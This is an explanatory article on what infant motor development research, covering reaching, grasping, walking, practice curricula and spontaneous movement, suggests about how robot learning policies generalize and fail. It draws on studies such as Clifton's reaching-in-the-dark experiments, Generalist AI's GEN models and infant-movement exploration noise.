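# What infant motor development research shows about how robot learners generalize and fail

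## How infants and robots learn to grasp

Infant motor development is the process by which babies gain control of their posture and movements, from early movements in the womb to reaching, sitting, crawling and walking. In robot learning, a machine learns movements from recorded examples or trial and error, so engineers don't have to program each one by hand. Grasping is a central problem in both. Infants and robots both have to turn limited practice into a skill that works on unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. Psychologists have studied infant reaching since the 1930s, and their experiments suggest where robots will cope and where they will fail. How far to trust those predictions depends on what infants and robots have in common.

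### The course of infant grasping

*The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* (Futagi, Toribe and Suzuki, 2012) reports that fetuses have been seen on ultrasound gripping the umbilical cord from 16 weeks' gestation. After birth, the same response is called the palmar grasp reflex. When an examiner presses a finger into a baby's palm, the baby's fingers close around it, and they cling when the examiner pulls slightly. All infants show the reflex for the first three months, and it has usually gone by six months, about when infants begin to use their hands voluntarily. Infants who lack cerebral hemispheres also have the reflex, so it does not depend on that part of the brain. It returns in some adults with damage to the frontal lobes, which suggests that the maturing brain suppresses the reflex rather than erasing it.

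Newborns also stretch their arms towards things in front of them, slowly and with poor aim. These movements, called pre-reaching, last until about 15 weeks and generally fail to make contact, according to *Learning and Acting in Peripersonal Space*. But newborns' arm movements become more coordinated and better directed when their bodies are fully supported, according to earlier studies cited in *The development of trunk control and its relation to reaching in infancy*. *Early infant's use of visual feedback in voluntary reaching* describes another experiment, in which newborns compensated for a load on an arm they could see, while a load on the arm they could not see pushed it out of place.

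Karl and Whishaw (2013), in *Different Evolutionary Origins for the Reach and the Grasp*, argue that picking up an object combines two movements, a reach that carries the hand to the object's location and a grasp that shapes the hand to the object's size and form. They cite evidence that the two begin separately in infants. At two months, babies cannot yet bring a hand to a toy, but they already bend and stretch single fingers and press their fingertips together in empty pincer grips.

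Authors disagree by several weeks about when infants first reach successfully. According to the trunk-control study, infants reach for objects from three months, mostly without success, and typically grasp them at four. Karl and Whishaw say that haphazard reaching for visible objects starts at about five months, and *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a review of research on early reaching, places the first clear signs of reaching between four and six. Much of the difference probably depends on whether each author counts a touch, a grasp, or a reach that reliably gets to the object.

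Infants first grasp with the whole hand. A seven-month-old who can see a toy clearly still reaches with an open hand, and turns and closes the fingers to fit the toy only after touching it. Karl and Whishaw call this touch-then-grasp. Adults do the same when they cannot see. In one experiment Karl and Whishaw review, blindfolded adults reached for a blueberry, a donut ball or an orange slice without knowing which it would be. They lowered an open hand from above until it touched the food, then shaped their fingers. Both groups use touch to find the object's size and shape, because the infants do not yet get this information from sight and the blindfolded adults cannot.

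Infants gradually learn to shape the hand before contact. The sticky-mittens review dates the first adjustments of the hand's opening and orientation to about seven or eight months, whereas Karl and Whishaw hold that accurate shaping is not complete until at least age two. The dates are compatible if infants begin shaping the hand at the earlier age and keep improving until the later one.

Infants begin to grip objects between thumb and finger towards the end of the first year. *Redefining cerebral palsy* (2026) describes them grasping first against the palm, then on the thumb side of the hand, then between the pads of thumb and finger at about 10 months and between the tips at about 10 to 12 months. Milestone lists for parents can give later ages than laboratory reports. The *9 Month Online Milestone Checklist* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines a milestone as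 something at least 75% of children can do by a given age, which is later than the age at which half of them can.

### Reaching without sight of the hand

For decades most researchers believed that infants learn to reach by watching their own hand, as Corbetta, Thurman and colleagues (2014) recount in *Mapping the feel of the arm with the sight of the object*. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had described his children bringing hand and object together in a single field of view. Later observers saw infants glance back and forth between hand and toy in the months before they could reach. Early reaches also seemed to fit this view because they are jerky and change direction several times, which researchers interpreted as corrections guided by sight. Visual servoing in robotics works the same way, with a controller that keeps shrinking the gap between gripper and target in the camera image.

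In *Is Visually Guided Reaching in Early Infancy a Myth?*, Clifton, Muir and colleagues (1993) tested whether infants need to see their hand when they first learn to reach. They tested seven infants repeatedly between the ages of 6 and 25 weeks. Each session had eight trials in the light and eight in complete darkness, where the object glowed or made a sound so that infants could locate it without seeing their hand or arm. If infants needed to see their hand to guide it, they should have started reaching later in the dark than in the light.

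The infants did not start reaching later in the dark. They first touched the object at a mean age of 12.3 weeks in the light and 11.9 weeks in the dark. They first grasped it at 16.0 weeks in the light and 14.7 weeks in the dark, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clifton and colleagues concluded that early reaching relies on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. With only seven infants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the older account predicted a delay in the dark, and both averages were earlier in the dark.

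*The transition to reaching* (Thelen, Corbetta and colleagues, 1993) observed four infants every week as they began to reach. As Corbetta and colleagues summarize this line of work, the infants' reaches zigzagged because they judged speed poorly and often moved too fast. A fast-moving upper arm pulls the forearm and hand off course, so the infants had to brake and steer back by changing muscle force, while their eyes stayed on the toy.

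The finding applies only to sight of the hand, since the infants in the dark could still see or hear the target, and only to the beginning of reaching. By the end of the first year, seeing the hand helps infants turn and shape it before contact, and 15-month-olds take longer to reach for a glowing object in the dark than for one in full view. Corbetta and colleagues tracked the eyes of three infants weekly for 11 weeks and found that, with some objects, the infants gradually came to look at the part of the object where their hand tended to land. They suggest that vision may at first follow the hand. Three infants are too few to settle the matter, and blind infants do begin to reach later than sighted ones.

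### How engineers train a robot to grasp

A robot arm that picks up a cup must turn sensor readings into movement many times a second. It does this with a policy, a learned function usually written π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action *a* for an observation *o*. The observation may contain camera images, joint angles (the nearest thing a robot has to proprioception) and an instruction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until it produces good actions. Suppose that the cup stands on the same mark in the middle of a table throughout training.

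One way to train the policy is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Engineers define a reward, for example 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. The robot, or a simulation of it, makes attempts, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Formally, the procedure searches for the weights that give the largest expected total reward, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the factor γ, slightly below one, makes early reward count for more than late reward. The start is the hard part because random arm movements almost never lift a cup, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. Engineers often add small rewards for partial progress, such as touching the cup.

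Imitation learning trains a robot on a person's successful demonstrations, so the robot needs no reward and no attempts of its own. The person steers the arm through the task, say 50 times, while a computer records each observation and the action the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy's weights so that it reproduces those choices, commonly by minimizing the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

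When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, small errors can compound. An error takes the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, and because the policy has no example to follow there, the next error is likely to be larger. Copying can also fail when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators took a cup by the handle and half by the rim, a policy that outputs a single best estimate may send the gripper to a point in between, where it can grasp neither. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robot learning could borrow from the nervous system, describes newer methods that avoid this compromise by representing the whole range of valid actions.

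A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and outputs robot movements. Engineers typically build one by adding a part that produces actions to a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate pictures and text. Zhang and Deng write that in nearly all imitation-learning and vision-language-action work, the policy outputs a target position, either an angle for each joint or a location and orientation for the gripper. The policy issues these targets 5 to 50 times a second, and a separate controller with fixed settings converts them into motor force at up to 1,000 cycles a second. The policy receives no information about how the controller does this.

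One pass through a large vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the joints need a new target about every 20 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have the model predict a "chunk" of targets covering half a second to two seconds, which the arm carries out while the model computes the next chunk. If somebody slides the cup 20 cm to the left just after a one-second chunk begins, the arm keeps moving toward the cup's old position until the chunk ends.

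A different problem arises when somebody moves the cup 20 cm to the left before the robot starts. The camera image shows the new position from the beginning, the instruction is the same, and the movement is no harder. But if the cup stood on the mark in all 50 demonstrations, the policy never had to learn to use the cup's position. The gripper may reach the cup, or it may close on empty air above the mark. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem if the cup was always on the mark, because every reward came from a movement to that spot.

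This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learner was trained on and those in which it is used. Whether moving the cup causes a shift depends on the positions used in training as well as how far it moves. If the demonstrators had placed the cup all over the table, a position 20 cm to the left would have been within the training range, so moving it there would not have caused a shift.

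### When infant findings can predict robot behaviour

While the cup stood on its mark, "move to the cup" and "move to the mark" always called for the same movement, so success in training cannot show which rule the policy follows. Any learner, infant or robot, faces the same ambiguity if its practice has never separated two cues. Infant research can inform research on robots when both learners' experience has the same structure, such as cues that always occurred together, and a test then separates those cues.

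When a baby sees a toy with nothing visible in front of it, the way to the toy is nearly always open, but transparent plastic is an exception. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) describes an experiment by the psychologist Adele Diamond, who put toys under boxes with an opening on one side. Nine-month-olds did better when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, they reached straight for the toy, hit the plastic and failed to look for the opening. Titzer, Thelen and Smith later gave some eight-month-olds transparent buckets to play with at home and others opaque ones. The parents' only instruction was to leave the buckets in the toy box. A month later, the infants who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the openings in transparent boxes, while the others still failed.

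Similarly, a robot policy whose training contained no transparent barriers should drive its gripper into the plastic. Training with such barriers may not help the robot as readily as it helped the infants, who learned about transparent surfaces by bumping into them and feeling them while they looked. A policy that copies recordings of people reaching neatly around a transparent wall gets the correct movements without the bumps, so it might learn the route around that one box and little about transparency. To get the same benefit as the infants, the robot would need training that includes this feedback as well as the objects.

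Other infant findings could be treated the same way, such as the A-not-B error, in which an infant watches somebody hide a toy in a new place but reaches for the old place. This error resembles the gripper closing above the mark, and also goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong goal. Showing that the structures match in these cases would take more evidence than the resemblance.

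Infants' early reaches and some robots' reaches are both jerky, but the causes seem to differ. Infants seem to reach jerkily because they cannot yet judge their arm speed. In a robot that computes its movements in chunks, Zhang and Deng trace one kind of jerk to the joins between chunks, because the model computes each chunk from an image that is already out of date and the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the last. Infants outgrow their jerkiness as they practise different speeds. That practice would not fix the robot's joins, which engineers smooth by averaging overlapping chunks or by making each new chunk fit the movements already under way. Resemblance had also misled psychologists within a single species, when they took the infants' zigzags for corrections guided by sight.

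Robot research also informs the study of infants. Karen Adolph, a psychologist who studies how infants learn to move, gave an invited talk called *Learning while developing* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. She said that infants practise an immense amount, in varied ways, with many errors and often without any goal. She cited robot models which suggest that such practice is ideally suited to building flexible behaviour. A robot model is evidence about infants to the extent that its practice, errors and changing body resemble theirs.

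Even where the cues match, infants and robots differ in ways that can make a prediction wrong. An infant's body grows while the infant is learning to use it. Adolph and Robinson (2015), in *Motor Development*, cite measurements of infants who grew 1.8 cm in a day. They also note that an eight-week fetus brings its hand to its face by bending the shoulder, because its arm is so short, but some weeks later has to bend the elbow. They argue that such constant change discourages infants from settling on fixed movements. A robot arm's dimensions stay fixed, so a policy can rely on them. The nearest equivalent to growth is a change of motors or controller settings. Zhang and Deng report that policies transfer poorly across such changes unless engineers prepare for them in training.

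Infants also start with inherited responses. The grasp reflex closes the hand around whatever presses on the palm, so babies hold things, and feel what holding is like, months before they can reach out and take them. A robot policy has only what its designers and training data supply. Infants also make more use of touch than most robots do. They learn by touch that they have reached an object, and for many months they shape their grasp by touch too. People of any age tighten a slipping grip by reflex within about a tenth of a second, before vision registers the slip. Most robot policies rely mainly on cameras. Some now take touch as an input, but Zhang and Deng judge that a shortage of data and slow control still limit this approach.

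Caregivers also help by holding up a baby's trunk, putting toys within reach and coaxing the baby into a first step. The person who sets up a robot's demonstrations does part of this job by deciding where to put the cup and how often to move it. But that person usually makes these choices in advance, while a parent can respond to what the baby has just managed to do.

The most consequential difference is probably where the experience comes from. Infants learn from their own movements, including the ones that miss, while a policy trained by imitation learns from someone else's movements, most of them successful. Reinforcement learning is closer to how infants learn because the robot's own failures shape what it does next, though an engineer still supplies the reward. Zhang and Deng add that a robot policy generally stops learning once it is in use, and that simple further training can erase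 what it could do before. A robot with fixed weights may keep repeating a missed grasp that an infant would be able to learn from on the next try.

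## What infants and robots practise, in what order and how much

A learner's curriculum is the content and order of what it experiences, whether or not anyone designed it. Engineers choose a robot's curriculum, at least in outline. Nobody plans an infant's, which depends on what the infant's body can do at a given age and what caregivers leave within reach. An infant's curriculum still follows a fairly regular order, and psychologists have measured enough of it to compare it with robot training.

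### Steps and objects

For a century, researchers studied infant walking mostly by having infants walk along a straight, even path. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues instead recorded infants at free play, one at a time, in a laboratory playroom with toys, stairs and a small slide. A caregiver stayed with each infant. Infants of 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Adolph told Chodosh (2019) that the step count rose to about 4,000 an hour when the caregiver did not join in the play.

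Infants at play rarely walk steadily in one direction. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, report that 30 to 50% of walking bouts last only one to three steps and that 73% of paths curve. Infants often stop without reaching a destination. Roboticists and therapists who teach walking usually begin with continuous forward steps in a straight line, which they consider the simplest case, but Adolph and her co-authors argue that infants solve a completely different problem.

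Infants spend much of the day in high chairs, car seats and people's arms, so multiplying the hourly rate by their waking hours would overstate the daily total. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers who are becoming skilled walkers. At the playroom rate, that many steps would take a little under four hours of free play.

*Infant exuberant object play at home* (Herzberg, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest equivalent to a step count for grasping. An experimenter filmed 40 infants aged 13, 18 and 23 months at home, visiting each infant twice for two hours. The researchers counted 10,015 bouts of handling an object, with a median length of 9.8 seconds. According to *Let Babies Play!* (2021), a summary from the Society for Research in Child Development, a bout counted only if the infant moved an object with the hands, so banging on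 a table or kicking a ball did not. Infants spent 60% of the time handling objects, and they handled boxes, pillows, remote controls and cabinet doors for as much of that time as toys.

Those figures work out to about 63 bouts an hour. Half of the bouts lasted under ten seconds, so together they took up at most about five of the 36 minutes that infants spent with objects in an average hour. Infants therefore handled dozens of things briefly and stayed much longer with a few.

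Text-message surveys can capture parts of an infant's day that a filmed visit misses. In *Infants’ Daily Routines Shape Opportunities for Perceptual-Motor Exploration*, Franchak, Ford and colleagues (2026) texted the caregivers of 120 infants at an unpredictable moment each hour, for ten hours a day, and asked what the infant was doing at that moment. Play took up 48% of waking time, meals 22% and errands 12%. During play, infants were holding an object in 36% of reports at 4 to 7 months and 45% at 10 to 13 months. The difference was larger at meals, where the figures were 24% and 51%.

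The figures for play are lower than the 60% in the home videos, partly because the infants were younger and partly because a hand can push a cabinet door without holding it. Weighting each activity by its share of the day gives a rough estimate of how long infants hold something: about a quarter of their waking time at 4 to 7 months and nearly two-fifths at 10 to 13 months.

All these numbers come from North American families, and most of the mothers in the home videos had degrees. Casillas and Elliott studied a Mayan and a Papuan community in *Cross-cultural differences in children's object handling at home*. Children in both communities often handled objects, but their patterns differed, probably because the communities differ in how they carry infants and in their daily activities. Among the nomadic Ache of Paraguay, adults carry infants for nearly all their waking time, so the New York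 figures are unlikely to apply to Ache infants.

### How the body sets the order

A newborn sees fine detail poorly and cannot hold up its head or sit. These limits narrow what it can learn about at first, which may help. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* tested this idea for vision by training neural networks to categorize images. Networks that briefly received blurred images at the start of training learned basic categories better early on. They kept this advantage after the images became sharp, and also when they had to learn finer distinctions. The study directly compared staged and unstaged training, but the networks only classified images, and learning to grasp might not benefit in the same way.

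Posture determines what the hands are free to do. An infant who props itself up on its arms cannot use them to explore a toy. Many infants learn to sit without support between four and seven months, which frees both hands and gives them a better view of their surroundings than lying face down. They can then hold an object up, look at it and turn it over, although somebody still has to put it within reach.

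Crawling lets infants fetch things for themselves but occupies their hands, which walking frees again. In the playroom study, new walkers travelled farther and faster than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, which may explain why infants who crawl well switch to walking even though they are bad at it at first. Infants who can walk also interact more with objects and with their caregivers. In the text-message study, infants were upright for 15% of playtime at 4 to 7 months and 43% at 10 to 13 months.

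Caregivers also change the order. The younger infants in that study spent 46% of their playtime held or in a seat or other device, compared with 17% for the older ones. Adolph and colleagues describe cultures in which infants never crawl, or crawl only after they can walk, and an Icelandic training programme in which infants stood alone at four months. A few minutes of daily practice in upright stepping leads infants to walk independently earlier. Growth makes some sequences much more likely than others, but it does not fix the age at which each skill appears.

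### Holding and releasing joints

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein proposed that learning a single movement also follows an order. An arm has about seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, between shoulder and wrist, but three numbers are enough to describe the hand's position in space. Countless combinations of joint angles therefore put the hand in the same spot. If each degree of freedom could take just ten positions, a learner would have ten million combinations to search. Holding four of the seven still would reduce that to a thousand. Bernstein suggested that learners start by "freezing" some joints, release them as they gain control, and eventually use the forces that the moving parts of the limb exert on one another.

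Some evidence suggests that infants simplify early reaching by holding the elbow still. *Proximodistal structure of early reaching in human infants* (Berthier, Clifton and colleagues, 1999) found that new reachers moved the hand mainly by rotating the shoulder and trunk, with little movement at the elbow. But fetuses already bend the elbow, and two-month-olds move single fingers, so if infants do hold the elbow still, they do it for a particular kind of reach. Weak muscles, or parents always holding the toy straight ahead, could also explain why the elbow stays still.

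Infants also differ in how they move at the start. Of the four whom Thelen and colleagues followed week by week, two flapped their arms vigorously and had to damp the movement, partly by tensing opposing muscles. The other two moved slowly and had to learn to use more force. Freezing describes the first pair better than the second. Adolph and colleagues go further in their review, arguing that typically developing children practise simple and complex movements all at once rather than mastering simple, isolated ones first. Their evidence comes from walking, so it does not establish whether the same is true of reaching.

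Researchers can lock a robot's joints and compare how it learns with and without them, which they cannot do with an infant. Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) tried this with a small humanoid robot that learned to swing like a pendulum, and found that it explored more efficiently when it started with fewer free joints. In a second study (Berthouze and Lungarella, 2004), they changed how the robot's surroundings acted on it, and freeing the joints once was no longer enough. The robot did best when it alternated between freezing and freeing them. Holding joints still can therefore help a learner, but the sequence Bernstein described is probably too simple even for swinging.

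### Staged training in robots

The iCub is a humanoid robot widely used in developmental robotics. It has the proportions of a four-year-old and 4,000 pressure sensors in its skin, according to *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (López, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2026). *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics* (Law, Shaw and colleagues, 2014) took the robot through stages copied from infancy. Starting from uncontrolled movements, it learned to direct its gaze, then to reach, and then to handle objects in simple ways. The software restricted the robot's movements at first and lifted each restriction once learning under it had levelled off. The study demonstrated only one staged sequence and had no matching robot with every joint available from the first day, so it did not measure how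 much the stages helped.

A curriculum can also adjust to the learner's success. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using reinforcement learning in simulation. Physical properties such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers each started at a single value. The training program regularly tested the policy at the edge of each property's range, then widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. On the simpler task of turning a block, OpenAI found that policies learned faster when the range grew than when it was fixed and wide from the beginning.

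OpenAI's result is good evidence that starting with easy conditions can help a robot hand learn. It is weaker evidence about infants, because OpenAI's system raised the difficulty only after the hand succeeded, while infants face harder tasks even if they aren't ready. An infant's arms grow longer and heavier whether or not the infant has learned to control them at their current size, and a new walker encounters stairs on the first day.

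Researchers could use MIMo, a simulated infant, to test the effect of growth itself. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) extends MIMo from a fixed age of 18 months to any age from birth to 24 months. The length of each body part follows a curve fitted to measurements of real children, f(x) = a log(x + b) + c, where x is age in months, so growth is fast at first and slower later. Strength increases with the volume of each body part, and a filter removes fine detail from MIMo's vision by an amount that depends on age.

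The only learning experiment in that paper concerns another feature, the delay in signals between body and brain. MIMo learned by reinforcement to touch a stationary target with sensory delays of 0, 50 or 200 milliseconds. It succeeded with every delay, but it learned more slowly as the delay increased, and its hand moved unsteadily at 200 milliseconds. The experiment did not compare a growing body with a fixed one. To do that, researchers would train one policy in a body that ages from birth to 24 months and another for the same amount of time in a body fixed at 24 months, then test both in the 24-month-old body.

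Infants also practise with a partner who responds to them. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, Fukushima and Tani (2026) compared one-way and two-way tutoring of a humanoid robot that had to pick up a cylinder from anywhere in a 36 cm circle and put it back in the centre. Each of the ten training phases consisted of one tutored attempt at a new position, then further training of the network. In one-way tutoring, the tutor moved the robot's arms through the whole task. In two-way tutoring, the robot made its own attempt and the tutor pushed only where necessary.

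After ten phases with a human tutor, the robot succeeded in 90% of tests after two-way tutoring and in 10% after one-way tutoring. One of the experimenters was the tutor, and could have helped one condition more without meaning to. Fukushima and Tani therefore repeated the experiment with a neural network as tutor. The network blended the two intended movements at every moment, as

movement = (1 − w) × robot's intention + w × tutor's intention.

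The weight w stayed at zero for small disagreements and rose towards one for large ones. It rose faster when the tutor's network predicted little variation at that point in the task. The success rate was 83% with two-way tutoring and 27% with one-way tutoring.

Fukushima and Tani attribute the difference to consistency. One-way demonstrations varied needlessly in path and timing, and the network may have averaged them into a movement that did not work. In two-way tutoring, the robot kept the parts of the movement it already knew and changed mainly the reach towards the new position. The human tutor also had to push less as the phases progressed. Both conditions had the same ten phases, so the experiment measures the value of a responsive tutor but does not show whether training in stages helps. It also covers only one simple task, in which a camera program supplied the cylinder's position.

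### Recorded human work

Developmental order now plays little part in the largest robot curricula. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a November 2025 robot model trained on 270,000 hours of people's manual work in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was then adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It used over half a million hours to train the April 2026 successor, GEN-1, in a first round called pretraining. The data came from people who wore inexpensive recording devices during millions of activities, and none came from robots. The model then learned each task from about one hour of robot data.

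This gives a curriculum of two stages, a long one on other people's movements and a short one on the robot's own body. Generalist AI tested whether the first stage matters. Without it, success on a set of tasks averaged 19%, compared with 64% for GEN-0. This comparison does not show the best order within the first stage, and the company did not report testing easy material first against everything mixed together. It also compared eight pretraining datasets, which ranged from recordings of specific tasks to recordings of people doing anything they liked. Errors in predicting the next movement differed by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets. The company concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the volume.

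In these systems, the direct evidence for starting small comes from experiments with blurred pictures, a swinging robot and a simulated hand. Nobody has yet shown that a robot learns to grasp better by going through postures in the same order as infants, although MIMo would now make that experiment fairly easy to run.

### Comparing the hours

Franchak and colleagues cite averages of 12.9 hours of sleep a day at six months and 12.6 at twelve months, which leaves about 11 hours awake, or about 4,000 hours over a year. The true figure for the first year is somewhat lower because newborns sleep for 16 to 18 hours a day. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are about 68 times the 4,000-hour estimate, and GEN-1's 500,000 are 125 times. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI was collecting two and a half times an infant's yearly waking hours each week.

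The ratio depends heavily on which hours are counted. The GEN recordings consist of manual work, but infants spend much of their waking time with empty hands. If infants hold objects for about 30% of their waking time between four months and a year, they get roughly 800 hours of practice handling objects, and the ratios rise to about 340 and 625. Learning from scratch by trial and error can take far more experience. OpenAI's robot hand used about 13,000 years of simulated experience for the Rubik's cube. That is some 114 million hours, more than 28,000 times an infant's waking hours in the first year. The real hand still solved only a fifth of the hardest scrambles.

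Infants' apparent advantage over GEN-0, learning at least 68 times as efficiently, may come partly from inheritance rather than better learning. Infants inherit the grasp reflex and brain networks that already resemble an adult's in important ways. These evolved over a very long time, none of which is counted in the 4,000 hours.

Infants may also learn more per hour than robots do, because they are acting and not copying recordings. *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants’ Object Exploration* compared acting with watching. In one group, parents gave their infants mittens that let them move toys. In the other, parents moved the toys while their infants watched. The researchers designed the two kinds of session to be alike in posture, toys and social contact, and asked parents to aim for 10 to 12 minutes at a time. The infants who moved the toys themselves showed lasting benefits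 in how they explored objects. In this study, infants gained more from acting than from watching, but the study doesn't measure the difference in a way that could correct the ratio of 68.

Touch makes an hour of infant play even harder to compare with an hour of recorded adult work. López and colleagues filmed just under two minutes of a six-month-old's movements and replayed them on the iCub and on simulated infants, including MIMo. They then used the simulated bodies to estimate what the infant would have seen and felt, including contacts between its hands and its own body. MIMo matched the infant's recorded posture best, to within 5 millimetres on average. Researchers could use this method to estimate how much touch an hour of infant play contains, and compare that with an hour of recorded adult work.

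Other differences make the robots look better than the ratio suggests. The GEN recordings range from peeling potatoes to threading bolts, and the trained models fold boxes and pack phones. No one-year-old can do any of this. An infant learns to control one body, though a growing one, while GEN-1 has to transfer what it learned from human hands to a robot it has never controlled. A fair measure of efficiency would compare how many hours each learner needs to reach the same level of skill. No published experiment has given one-year-olds and a GEN model the same grasping test.

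Generalist AI's own results show why the amount of data a robot needs depends on the level of skill. In GEN-0, prediction error fell with the amount of pretraining data D as L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where D_c and α are constants for a given task. Under such a rule, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which would be 1,024 times as much if α were 0.1. Nearly all the training hours can then go into the last improvements, and a robot that only had to match a one-year-old might need a small fraction of the 270,000 hours. The ratio is best read as a description of two training histories.

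### Are helpless infants pretraining?

GEN-1's long first stage may have a counterpart in infancy. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, ask why human infants stay helpless for so long when chickens and horses walk the day they are born. The traditional answer is that human babies are born early, with immature brains, either because their heads would not fit through the birth canal after a longer pregnancy or because their mothers could not supply enough energy for one.

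Cusack and his co-authors dispute that the human brain is immature at birth. They use a model that lines up the timing of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species. On that scale, humans are born at a relatively late stage, much later than mice. Brain scans of newborns show many of the connections and networks found in adults, and within months infants' brains respond selectively to faces, places and bodies. The researchers argue that immaturity of the brain therefore cannot explain why infants are helpless.

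They propose that infants spend the helpless period building a foundation model. In machine learning, this is a large network that first learns general patterns from its input, for instance by predicting missing parts of it, and can then learn many particular tasks quickly. The first stage is called self-supervised learning because it needs no labels or rewards. Very young infants know too few words to learn from labels and can do too little to learn much from rewarded action, but they can see, hear and feel a great deal. On this view, they learn the patterns first and connect them to speech and movement later, which is why their behaviour shows little of this learning for months.

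The argument also relies on machine learning for movement. A simulated agent trained by reward to walk has to start again to learn to run, but an agent that watches without acting before it practises with rewards can adapt to many tasks. Cusack and his co-authors take this as proof that a long phase without action can sometimes give the best final performance, even in a motor skill. They also estimate that infants need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than machines. That gap is much larger than a factor of 68 because they compare infants with image and language models.

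The theory's weak point is the claim that young infants do little. Infants begin to reach and grasp well before they crawl, and at 4 to 7 months they hold something during more than a third of their play. It is hard to see how they could do this if their learning were not yet connected to movement. The theory's proponents accept that infants are active and steer their own experience through curiosity. They mean chiefly that crawling, walking and talking come late. A milder version of the theory, in which early learning is mostly but not wholly perceptual, is still consistent with the evidence on reaching.

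Infants may also walk late simply because balancing on two legs is difficult and needs a body of suitable strength and proportions. Cusack and colleagues list this possibility among their open questions. They also raise the difficulty that macaques seem to develop visual representations much like ours after a shorter helpless period. Their theory predicts that human representations will contain extra features that support specifically human skills, and that new brain systems for choosing actions will come into use as the helpless period ends. Testing both predictions requires imaging infants' brains over time and comparing the results with networks trained in each way.

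Infants whose caregivers restrict their movement offer a partial test. In parts of central Asia, caregivers bind infants from neck to toe in a cradle, where they can still see, hear and have company. Adolph and colleagues report that such restriction delays sitting and walking relative to Western norms, even when infants do not lack social contact. So perception does not replace practice in these skills. But the delay is compatible with the infants having been forming a foundation model while they were bound, and lacking only its second stage. A better test would be whether these infants, once free to move, need fewer hours of practice than younger infants did to reach the same skill.

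## How infants and robots explore

How much a learner gains from practice depends on what it tries. Infants wave and kick with no evident goal, repeat movements that make something happen, and pursue particular goals such as grasping a toy. Engineers have built robot versions of all three, for example by adding random noise to a robot's actions or letting it choose its own goals.

### Spontaneous movement

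Spontaneous movement is movement an infant makes with no evident goal. Fujihira and Taga (2023) report in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* that it starts at about 7.5 weeks of gestation. From shortly before birth until about two months, infants make writhing movements, mainly from the shoulders and hips. *Developmental Trajectories of Hand Movements in Typical Infants and Those at Risk* describes the smaller, slower "fidgety" movements of the outer parts of the limbs that follow between two and five months.

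Infants often touch their own bodies and their surroundings as they make these movements. *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment* (DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues, 2018) followed four infants weekly from the age of three weeks until they could control their heads. In most sessions, the infants touched their own bodies or the floor up to 200 times, in as many as 18 places.

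When an arm moves fast, each segment exerts forces on the next. García Guzmán and Ros, in *Infants' spontaneous movements explore arm dynamics*, analysed 476 arm movements from 20 infants and compared them with two sets they generated artificially, one resembling reaches and one designed to bring out these forces as strongly as possible. The infants' movements fell between the two sets. An infant who waves an arm thus has more chance to learn about these forces than one who only reaches, although this does not show that infants wave their arms in order to learn.

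### Infant movement as exploration noise

A reinforcement learning policy that always takes the best action it has found so far will never discover a better one. Engineers therefore add random noise to its actions during training, usually white noise, in which each random push is independent of the one before.

White noise makes an arm tremble without moving it far, because its random pushes mostly cancel out. A hand that receives 100 pushes of 1 mm each, forwards or backwards at random, typically ends up about 10 mm from where it started. If all the pushes went the same way, it would travel 100 mm. Noise in which each push resembles the last few typically moves the hand a distance between these two.

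The spectrum of a noise describes this resemblance. Any fluctuating signal is a sum of slow and fast waves, and the spectrum S(f) gives the power of the waves at each frequency f. In many natural signals it follows the rule

S(f) ∝ 1/f^β.

White noise has β = 0, so slow and fast waves have equal power. At β = 1, called pink noise, a wave that repeats every ten seconds has ten times the power of one that repeats every second. At β = 2, called red noise, it has a hundred times the power. A larger β makes the noise smoother and the arm drift further before turning back.

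Noise can also be too smooth to explore well. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, López, Ernst and colleagues (2026) simulated points wandering in a square. With white noise the points stayed near the middle, and with red noise they tended to get stuck at the edges. Values of β between 0.5 and 1 covered the square best, though white noise would work better in a smaller square and red noise in a larger one.

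López and colleagues then measured β in 19 videos of four infants aged 8 to 30 weeks, who lay on their backs and moved freely. Software located the wrists and ankles in every frame, and the researchers calculated the spectrum of these joints' velocities. The fitted β rose steadily with age, from 0.69 at 8 weeks to 0.88 at 30 weeks, so the infants' movements became smoother.

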